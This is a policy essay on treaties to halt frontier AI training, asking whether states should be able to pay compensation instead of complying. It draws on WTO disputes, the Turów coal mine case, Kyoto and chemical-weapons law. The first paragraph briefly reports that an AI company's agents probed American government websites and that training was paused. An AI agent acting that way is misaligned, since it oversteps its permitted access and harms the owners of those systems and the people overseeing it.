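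Some heads of AI companies want to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to placing the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The companies made these decisions themselves, and no foreign state can enforce them.

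### What the drafts do about a breach

The more detailed draft comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure computing work. Some existing models exceed that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body could order a pause if a model in training showed worrying abilities.

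A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that did not resolve the matter, the complaint could go to an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Under Article XI of the draft, the Council could do four things to a violator:

- require more monitoring or restrictions
- require it to give up AI hardware
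- call for sanctions
- recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

Protective Actions are a last resort, and outside emergencies states must try measures such as sanctions first. Payment is not on the list.

The Council acts by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for an accused member, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, as accused members could under the GATT. But a state would not need the Council's permission to take Protective Actions, which the Council reviews only afterwards. A violator that settled with one rival could therefore still face an attack from another.

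Leaving the agreement would not free a state either. It could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after it left.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier, with much weaker enforcement. His draft requires states to report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council and to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. It sets no penalties or price for breach.

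Other proposals rely on different threats. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips would need to operate, deactivating the chips, or restricting trade. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses chips that can prove how their owners use them, expects other states to retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. This resembles WTO retaliation but is more dangerous, because a state that answers one prohibited training run with another adds to the risk. Brazil's threatened tax on American cars would not have pushed the cotton price down further.

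Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that states cannot shut down one another's chips, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by contrast, argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous to everyone in it that rational leaders who understood this would need little enforcement. If so, few states would want to buy permission to breach, and those that did would be the ones least worried about the danger.

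None of these works examines a buy-out. The four questions below come from the trade cases, and applying them to a halt obligation is an inference, as are the calculations.

### Can the harm be measured?

Arbitrators found the harm hard to price in the cotton and gambling cases, although both concerned lost sales, which have a value in money.

If one state trains a better model in a prohibited run while others obey the limit, its companies could take customers from theirs, and arbitrators could estimate the lost revenue about as well as they did for Antigua. But the drafts aim to prevent the risk of a catastrophe. Because that catastrophe may never occur, its price has to be an expected loss, calculated by multiplying the size of the catastrophe by the probability that the run added.

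Nobody knows how much one training run adds to the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. If a run adds one chance in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 billion, and if it adds one in 100, the expected loss is $1 trillion. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, but that figure covers all future AI development and is little help in estimating what one more run would add. There is also no agreed way to value extinction in money.

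A price based on how far a training run exceeds the limit could be much too high or much too low, because computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they set the limit low for that reason. A run slightly above it might therefore do no harm.

### Would those harmed be those paid?

The United States based its cotton payments on Brazil's 5.1 per cent share of the estimated harm. A halt obligation protects far more people. Scher and colleagues treat the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every party, and the extinction they want to prevent would also affect states outside the agreement and future generations.

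Suppose a training run imposes a risk worth $1 billion on each of 190 countries. If the violator fully compensates only its most powerful accuser, it pays $1 billion for a risk worth $190 billion. Under the WTO system, the payment would probably go to a state able to retaliate, which for AI means the United States, China or a few others. A small country with no AI industry would probably be left out of the settlement, as the West African cotton growers were.

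If the violator instead needed every country's consent, any country could refuse or hold out for more compensation. Pauwelyn distinguishes two-way trade promises from duties that a state owes to all the others. A duty to halt AI training seems to belong in the second group, in which case two states could not waive it between themselves.

A common fund would spread the money more widely and could finance inspections or safety research, which might slightly reduce the danger for everyone. But research funded after a breach may come too late to make the new model safe.

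### Can the breach be undone while the case is heard?

The arbitrators issued their award on 31 August 2009, 53 months after the WTO adopted the cotton ruling on 21 March 2005. The delay cost foreign growers money, but it did not make the breach irreversible. The United States could end a cotton subsidy at any time, and the world price would then recover. American growers kept their past gains, but paying one subsidy did not make it harder to stop the next one.

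AI changes a great deal in less time than that. The research group METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is about a 270-fold increase in 36 months, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

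Progress on some tests is faster still. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, and the best leading model scored about 0.5 per cent. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions. This rise took about six months, which is how long the WTO gives a state to deal with an actionable subsidy.

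A ruling could also be out of date by the time it arrived. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for 53 months, a developer could reach the same level of ability with less than a hundredth of the computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that as the requirement falls, more actors can violate an agreement. The MIRI draft restricts research partly to slow this decline in required computing power.

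The breach can be very short. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach it in about three hours, well before the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging a complaint. A training run 100 times larger would take about 12 days. The DSU normally allows 60 days for consultations alone.

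Once training ends, the state has a model that it can copy. It could delete the model and surrender the chips, but other governments would find it hard to confirm that no copy remained. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models that developers have already released openly. Under a rule like the WTO's, which does not require payment for past harm, a state that finished its training run and then promised not to start another could owe nothing.

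Scher and colleagues chose a timetable of hours and days so that states might wait for a decision before taking Protective Actions. That could work for a long training run that inspectors detect early, but it could not reverse a run that had already finished.

### Does the price exceed the gain?

The cotton payments were small compared with American spending on cotton, and they are tiny compared with spending on AI.

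Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report on their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend as much in about ten hours as the United States paid Brazil in total ($805.5 million).

A newer comparison is Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. The maximum fine on a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to a Reuters report that cited Bloomberg.

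| | Amount | Share of the four companies' planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton payments, per year | $147.3 million | 0.02% |
| Largest EU fine on a turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 0.08% |
| All cotton payments, 2010 to 2014 | $805.5 million | 0.11% |
| New funding sought by OpenAI | $30 billion | 4.1% |
| Planned investment by the four companies in 2026 | $725 billion | 100% |

The EU fines apply to companies, not states, and the Act contains no general duty to halt training. Paying a fine also doesn't entitle a company to carry on, because the Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the fine rises with the company's turnover, which is an improvement on a fixed sum such as the $147.3 million.

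Investment is an imperfect measure of what a state would gain by breaking a halt. Much of the $725 billion pays for ordinary cloud services and for running existing models, which the MIRI draft would still allow. But if even 1 per cent depended on prohibited training, that share would be $7.25 billion a year, 49 times the annual cotton payment. A government might also expect a military or economic lead, which it could value more than its companies' earnings.

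Negotiators could set the price of continued training above any likely gain from it. No state would then expect to profit from paying, so the price would work as a ban. If the price were lower, the states that expected to gain most from continuing to train would pay it.

### When the payer cannot cover the loss

Damages discourage harmful conduct only if the person who causes the harm can pay for it. Someone who owns $1 million loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $1 million or $1 billion. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, and the economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, because part of the loss will fall on others.

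A rich state can easily afford compensation for its cotton subsidies, but it could be judgment-proof for AI, meaning that it could cause more harm than it is able to pay for. Suppose a state can pay at most $30 trillion, about a year's output of the American economy. A training run would earn it $1 trillion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the rest of the world $1,000 trillion. The expected harm is $10 trillion, ten times the gain, so the run would not be an efficient breach. But the state's expected payment is only 1 per cent of $30 trillion, or $300 billion. It therefore expects to gain $700 billion after compensation, and it goes ahead with the run.

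If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect compensation. A promise of compensation would therefore not deter the state, although it would still have its own survival to consider.

One solution is to charge for the risk in advance. The state in the example would have to pay $10 trillion before it started, and would not find the run worthwhile. Paying in advance avoids the limit on what the state could pay later, but it brings back the problem of measurement. The right charge would be $1 trillion if the true chance of catastrophe were 0.1 per cent, and $100 trillion if it were 10 per cent. The state would probably argue for the lowest estimate, and no court could seize the money if it refused to pay.

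### The case for allowing payment

The best argument for a payment option is that more states might join a treaty that has one. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. He also thinks a treaty that leaves them too little freedom is more likely to end in violations. Bagwell makes a similar case for flexibility in trade agreements.

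But a treaty can let states leave without letting them pay to breach it. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that allows withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. A state that withdraws gives up the benefits of membership, and the others know they can no longer rely on it. If a state could instead pay to breach, it would keep its membership, and the others might go on obeying a limit it no longer follows.

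The agreement may also work without every hesitant state. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI's governance team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could enforce a halt without worldwide membership. If so, weakening the obligation to attract more members would be less useful, though the coalition would still need the United States and probably China.

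Payment could also limit the harm from false alarms. A safe model might fail a test, and a long halt would then waste money and delay useful products. If a halt costs $2 billion a month and the experts take six months to clear the model, the mistake costs $12 billion. A state that was sure its model was safe could pay to continue training.

But paying shows only that the state is confident or expects a large gain, not that the model is safe. If several governments assess the same warning, the one that most underestimates the danger will be the most willing to pay. The MIRI draft has better ways to deal with mistakes, since its technical body can lift a pause, change the limits or exempt activities it considers safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

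Payment makes most sense for minor breaches. The MIRI draft requires states to update their registers of large chip clusters at least every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. If a state files a register a week late, the cost of the extra inspections is easy to calculate, and the payment can go to the inspectors. The state can still file the register, and a daily charge can easily exceed what it saved by filing late.

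*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes responses to unclear signs of a violation, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. A charge for late reports would fit among the milder ones. It would be dangerous only if states could pay it instead of reporting, because they could then keep a cluster hidden.

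### Paying others to comply

States can also use money to support a halt. In the cotton deal, the state breaking the rules paid another to tolerate the breach. Under a halt agreement, the states that want the halt could pay those that lose most from it, and all of them would still have to comply.

Several proposals include incentives of this kind. Scher and colleagues suggest offering new members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so that they would not help other countries build weapons. Miotti's draft commits states to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal that would also penalize states for staying out, by having certified states restrict trade in AI products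 with uncertified ones.

The same approach could deal with false alarms. In some countries, a company that asks a court to stop a rival's project before trial must deposit money to cover the rival's losses if the order proves wrong. States that call for a halt could make a similar deposit, which the halted state would receive if the experts later cleared the model. None of the drafts proposes this. The deposit would compensate the halted state for waiting, whereas a buy-out would let it continue training while the experts were still deciding.

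If governments pay a state to stop a dangerous AI project, other states may start one in order to be paid. The states that want a halt could reduce this risk by basing payments on the chips and staff each country had before negotiations began, but they would then pay the most to the countries that had raced hardest to develop AI.

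## Which treaty clauses keep the duty alive after payment?

A treaty can make a state pay for breaking a duty and still require it to comply. EU law and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases both work this way, and the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't let a state pay instead of complying. None of them has reliably stopped a determined government. The closest precedent for paying to end a halt order is Poland's dispute with Czechia over the Turów coal mine. Poland ignored an order to stop mining and then settled with Czechia, and the order lapsed the next day.

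### The order to stop mining at Turów

Turów is an open-cast lignite (brown coal) mine in Poland, close to the Czech and German borders. Its licence ran until April 2020, and Poland extended it by six years without assessing the environmental effects. Czechia feared that the mine would drain its groundwater, and on 26 February 2021 it sued Poland in the EU's Court of Justice.

On 21 May the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to stop extraction immediately until the Court decided the case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland must immediately cease lignite extraction activities in the Turów mine* (2021). This was an interim measure, which a court uses to prevent damage that its final judgment could not undo. PGE, the energy company that runs the mine, said the same day that it would keep mining. Poland argued that the neighbouring power plant could never restart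 once it shut down. The plant produced 7 per cent of the country's electricity, according to Notes from Poland (2026).

Czechia then asked for a penalty of €5 million a day. On 20 September the Court's vice-president set it at €500,000 a day, payable to the EU budget. *Advocate General Kokott* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) notes that the Court had never before used a daily penalty to enforce an interim measure.

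The penalty was far below the cost of obeying the order. MRF's *EU-Domstolens vicepræsidents kendelse af 20. september 2021, sag C-121/21 R* (2021), a Danish edition of the penalty order, records a Czech estimate that stopping the mining would cost about €3 billion. Spread over a year, that is €8.2 million a day, or 16 times the penalty. The Court did not endorse this estimate, and Czechia had an interest in a high figure. But even if the cost was a tenth as large, continuing to mine and paying the penalty was still cheaper than stopping.

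### The settlement and the unpaid penalties

The two prime ministers settled the case on 3 February 2022 for €45 million. Poland paid €35 million to Czechia, and PGE's foundation paid €10 million to the Liberec Region, across the border from the mine, according to the Polish news agency PAP (2022). The Czech government's *The Prime Ministers of the Czech Republic and the Republic of Poland* (2022) lists the other terms. Poland would finish an underground wall to hold back the groundwater, build an earth bank against noise and dust, and give Czechia data on the mining. The Court would supervise the agreement for five years. The mine and power plant would continue to operate, according to the Polish government's announcement, *Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki* (2022).

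Hours before the signing, an advocate general, who advises the Court's judges, had proposed that they find Poland in breach. The judges never ruled, because Czechia withdrew and the Court closed the case on 4 February. In Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Czechia-Poland Turów coal mine deal leaves Czech locals thirsty for justice* (2022), a campaign group complained that the governments had negotiated in secret and left out the people who were losing their water. It also claimed that experts, and even PGE, expected the wall to fail.

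Poland had paid none of the penalties, so the European Commission deducted them from EU money due to Poland. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court maintains Poland's obligation to pay the daily penalty* (2024) gives the total as €68.5 million for 20 September 2021 to 3 February 2022, which is €500,000 for each of the 137 days. Poland owed no penalty for the 122 days of mining between the halt order and the penalty order.

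| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated cost of halting for the 259 days from the order to the settlement, at the Czech rate | €2.1 billion |
| Penalties | €68.5 million |
| Settlement payment | €45 million |
| Penalties and settlement together | €113.5 million, about 5 per cent of the estimated cost |

The total leaves out what Poland and PGE spent on the wall and the other works.

Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the penalties retroactively. Advocate General Juliane Kokott agreed in July 2025, reasoning that an interim order serves the main case, so if the parties end that case by agreement, everything that depended on it should lapse too. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 22 January 2026. It said the penalties protect the general interest in making states obey EU law, so two governments cannot cancel penalties that are already due (*The Court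 of Justice dismisses Poland’s appeal against the judgment*, 2026).

Poland had also objected that collecting penalties already accrued makes settlement less attractive. The General Court, the EU's lower court, had answered in 2024 that Poland still gained by settling, because the penalty stopped on 4 February instead of running until a judgment. The court was right that, at any point, a state gains by stopping further penalties. Under Kokott's rule, a state could have ignored the order for years and then cancelled everything it owed by satisfying its opponent.

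The Commission used the same deductions in a dispute over Poland's judicial reform, where it recovered €320.2 million. Poland claimed that a June 2022 law entitled it to a reprieve, but the General Court upheld the deductions because Poland had not fully complied, Euronews (2025) reported. The EU can collect this way because it pays Poland large agricultural and regional subsidies.

Poland is still trying to get the Turów money back. On 21 May 2026, exactly five years after the halt order, it sued for damages of €68,591,910.95 plus interest, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). The mine is still open. In 2023 Poland extended its licence to 2044, and the next year a Warsaw court overturned the environmental permit, according to Notes from Poland (2024). In July 2026 the country's highest administrative court let a 2020 environmental decision take effect while challenges continue. PGE said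 this secured the mine's operation, according to *Sąd nie ma wątpliwości* on the mining news site netTG.pl.

So the settlement ended the halt but left the penalties in place. PISM (2022), a Polish foreign policy institute, judges that taking the dispute to the EU strengthened Czechia's negotiating position. The halt order helped Czechia get a better price, and Czechia could then give up the order.

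### Penalties after a final judgment

The Turów penalty came from the Court's power to order interim measures. The EU's usual penalties come from Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and they apply only when a state loses a case and still does not comply. The Commission then brings a second case, and the Court may impose a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. Article 260 separately requires the state to comply with the first judgment, so paying does not end that duty.

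The Commission proposes an amount based on how serious the breach is, how long it has lasted and how much the state can afford. Because the amount is not tied to the victim's loss, it avoids the problem that made the cotton payments so low.

The results of these penalties vary. Greece was the first state to pay. In 2000 the Court ordered it to pay €20,000 a day over a rubbish dump in Crete, and it closed the dump the following year. In 2015 the Court ordered Italy to pay €20 million at once and €120,000 a day until the Campania region had enough waste plants. Italy paid for years. It was still legally in breach during that time, but the daily payments must have felt much like a fee.

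### Kyoto's 30 per cent addition

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialized states accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. A state that emitted too much would have to make up the excess in the next period, with 30 per cent added. If its limit was 100 million tonnes and it emitted 110 million, it would lose 13 million tonnes from its next allowance. The state therefore owed more of the same performance, and could not settle the debt with a fine. (It could buy unused allowances from other states, but that counted as compliance.)

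The rule worked only if the state accepted a limit for the next period, which it was not obliged to do. Canada was on course to exceed its limit by a wide margin when it gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Its environment minister put the cost of buying enough allowances at about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period ended, and Canada never faced the deduction. Japan and Russia stayed in the Protocol but took no limits for the second period. The amendment that created those limits came into force on 31 December 2020, the day the second period ended.

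The 30 per cent rule was also legally weak, because Article 18 of the Protocol requires an amendment for any binding penalty and the parties adopted the rule by a simple decision.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not set a payment for breach. Under Article XII, its members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and, in especially grave cases, refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

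Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons. Russia and China vetoed UN Security Council sanctions in February 2017. The Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after attacks that its investigators had attributed to the Syrian air force. Referring a breach to the Security Council works only if the Council acts, and two of the states most likely to breach an AI halt hold vetoes there.

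The Convention did better with states that were merely late. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. The other members required regular progress reports and planned completion dates, without fining either state or excusing it from the duty. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both governments wanted to finish, though, whereas a state in the middle of a profitable training run would not want to halt it.

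### Who can release a state from a duty to everyone?

Under Article 45 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, an injured state loses its claim if it validly waives it or accepts by its conduct that the claim has lapsed. A state that settles, as Czechia did, can give up only its own claim.

Article 48 covers duties that protect a shared interest of a group of states, or that a state owes to the whole international community. Any state in the group may demand that the violator stop and may seek reparation on behalf of the victims, even if the breach has not harmed that state in particular. In 2012 the International Court of Justice applied this principle in Belgium's case against Senegal under the Convention against Torture. It held that every party to the convention had an interest in seeing Senegal prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former ruler of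 Chad. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016.

Article 42 treats every party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others, and the Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example. A duty to halt AI training may fall under the same rule. If 40 states agree to halt, and one resumes training and pays its main rival to accept the breach, the other 38 can still demand that it stop.

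A right for other parties to sue keeps the duty alive only if they use it. EU law let any member state, or the European Commission, sue Poland over the Turów licence, but none of them kept the halt in force after Czechia withdrew its case. The International Law Commission left open whether states that rely on Article 48 of its articles on state responsibility may take countermeasures, so a treaty should settle that point.

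### Clauses for a halt agreement

The published draft AI agreements do not rule out a private settlement between a violator and its main rival. Five clauses would make such a settlement harder, but each has a drawback.

A treaty could allow an interim halt order, which would stop a training run while the dispute is being decided. The EU Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów 84 days after Czechia sued, which is too slow for a training run that lasts days or weeks. A small panel on permanent duty could decide within 48 hours, and its order could expire after 14 days unless a full tribunal renewed it. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so they can resume after a mistaken halt more easily than Poland thought it could restart the power plant supplied by the mine. However, rivals could use accusations to delay one another, and some governments may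 refuse to join if foreign judges can stop a national project on early evidence.

The treaty should state that paying does not suspend or end the duty to halt, and that no settlement cancels penalties already due. The penalty should run from the day of the halt order, so that a state does not get a penalty-free period like Poland's 122 days. A daily rate alone would not work for short breaches. If it started at $10 million and doubled every week, it would exceed $10 billion a day after ten weeks, but a 12-day breach would cost only $170 million in total. The tribunal therefore needs the power to add a lump sum, as under Article 260. Penalties large enough to matter also give a state a reason to leave the treaty, as Canada did when compliance became expensive.

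A halt agreement would have no farm subsidies to deduct penalties from, but members could pay a deposit on joining and forfeit it for a serious breach. Suppose a state deposits $20 billion and inspectors have an even chance of detecting a secret training run. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the deposit deters only runs worth less than that. If the money could earn 4 per cent elsewhere, the state forgoes $800 million a year unless the fund pays interest. Rich states would also have to trust whoever holds the money. China in particular has seen Western governments freeze about $300 billion of Russian reserves since 2022, so this may be the hardest clause to negotiate.

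**Collective consent to settlements.** The WTO agreement's waiver rule, which is separate from its dispute rules, offers a model. Three quarters of the members can waive an obligation in exceptional circumstances, but the waiver must have an end date, and members must review it every year if it lasts more than a year. A halt agreement could require the same majority, excluding the accused state, before any settlement ends a halt order. Inspectors would first have to confirm that training had stopped. Requiring unanimity would protect every member but let any one of them block a sensible deal. With a three-quarters rule, a rich violator could still try to buy votes, and the United States and China might insist on a veto.

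The treaty could list which late filings count as minor breaches that a state may settle with a fixed charge. A third offence within a year would count as a serious breach, so that no state could stay secret indefinitely by paying the charge again and again. The list would need regular revision, because a reporting failure that is harmless today could hide a dangerous project once training needs fewer chips.

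All five clauses are worth little if a state can withdraw as soon as it receives an order. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty normally still owes what it owed before leaving, so the penalties would survive but the duty to halt would end. Negotiators could provide that a withdrawal takes effect only after any pending case has ended, but some governments would then refuse to sign, and others might leave anyway. If negotiators have to give something up, they should give up the deposits. A rule that payment never ends the duty, and that two states cannot settle the matter between themselves, places no burden on a government that intends to comply.
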